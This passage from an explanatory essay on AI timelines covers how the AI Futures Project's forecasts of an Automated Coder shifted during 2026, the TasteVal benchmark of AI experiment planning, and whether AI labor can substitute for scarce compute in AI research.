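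Kwa combines labor and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, while the AI Futures Model uses a slightly negative ρ. He expects this choice to make little difference because both inputs grow quickly in his model, and the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The earlier table supports him at the lower end of that range, where the two formulas give 3.2× and 2.9×. However, his model doesn't test a sharp slowdown, since compute still grows about 1.9× a year in 2032.

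### How the forecasters' dates moved

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and Lifland adjust the model's output to reflect their own judgment. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland set his date later than the model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

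Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New results led them to shorten the doubling time they expected for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

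In its next update, AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again and added two other forecasting methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made coders twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates.

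The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and all three use the same assumptions about future compute. Those assumptions hadn't changed since December 2025, so the shifts in 2026 came from evidence about what AI could do, and the dates don't reflect SemiAnalysis's large cuts to its hardware forecasts in November and December. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments.

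One change in this update makes hardware more important in the model. Earlier versions let a developer benefit from a better algorithm immediately. The new version simulates the training run needed to put the algorithm to use, so even an AI that is brilliant at research has to wait for its successor to finish training. This delay makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

### Is AI already replacing experimental compute?

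The most direct evidence that AI can make up for scarce hardware comes from *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI plans experiments. In each of its eight AI research tasks, the AI designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments so that the score doesn't depend on the AI's own coding. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same compute budgets.

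At a budget of 40 GPU-hours, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. A developer whose experimental compute grows 4× a year would need about seven months to get the same gain from new chips. Among the 20 models tested, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. If the faster rate continued, efficiency would grow 16× a year, far faster than hardware could plausibly grow.

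But the tasks are much easier than frontier research. Each runs on a single H100 and has an easily checked result, and the models succeeded mostly by refining known methods instead of inventing new ones. The researchers chose the problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research taste. The benchmark also can't show whether AI could avoid the large experiments that developers run because small ones are misleading. On the other hand, the best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, and the researchers say they did little to optimize the models' performance.

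Developers are also using more chips to run AI models that help with research. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thought the extra AI labor was worth more than the experiments. But the share may have started close to zero, and OpenAI hasn't published how it splits its research compute.

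Google DeepMind's statements give mixed evidence. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

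The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than one of self-sustaining acceleration.

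Both statements could be true. AI might do much useful work while ideas get harder to find, so that overall progress stays steady. It might also let the company release models more often without making each year's improvement larger. The October report deserves more weight on speed because it cites measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgment in an interview. But neither shows what would happen with less hardware, since Google was still adding chips.

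### What would settle the disagreement

A real slowdown in compute growth would be the most informative test. Suppose growth in a leading developer's research compute fell from 4× a year to 2× a year for two years. If the doubling time for time horizons rose from four months to eight, Whitfill and colleagues' view would look right. If it stayed at four months, AI labor would probably be making up for the slower growth in compute. Observers would need to track total research compute, because a developer can hide a shortage for several years by moving chips from experiments to final training runs.

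Developers could learn much of this sooner by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. If teams with ten times as many agents but the same chips made little more progress, compute would be the limit. A survey of research managers could also estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, although managers may not judge this well.

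Other signs would be easier to see from outside. The case for progress on fixed hardware would be much stronger if AI beat experts at planning experiments that take thousands of chips, or if each new point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by more than 15%. A rise in Google DeepMind's capability trend without a matching rise in compute would also support it. The case for a compute limit would be stronger if developers filled their laboratories with AI researchers and progress still did not speed up, or if the AI researchers spent a growing share of their time waiting for chips.
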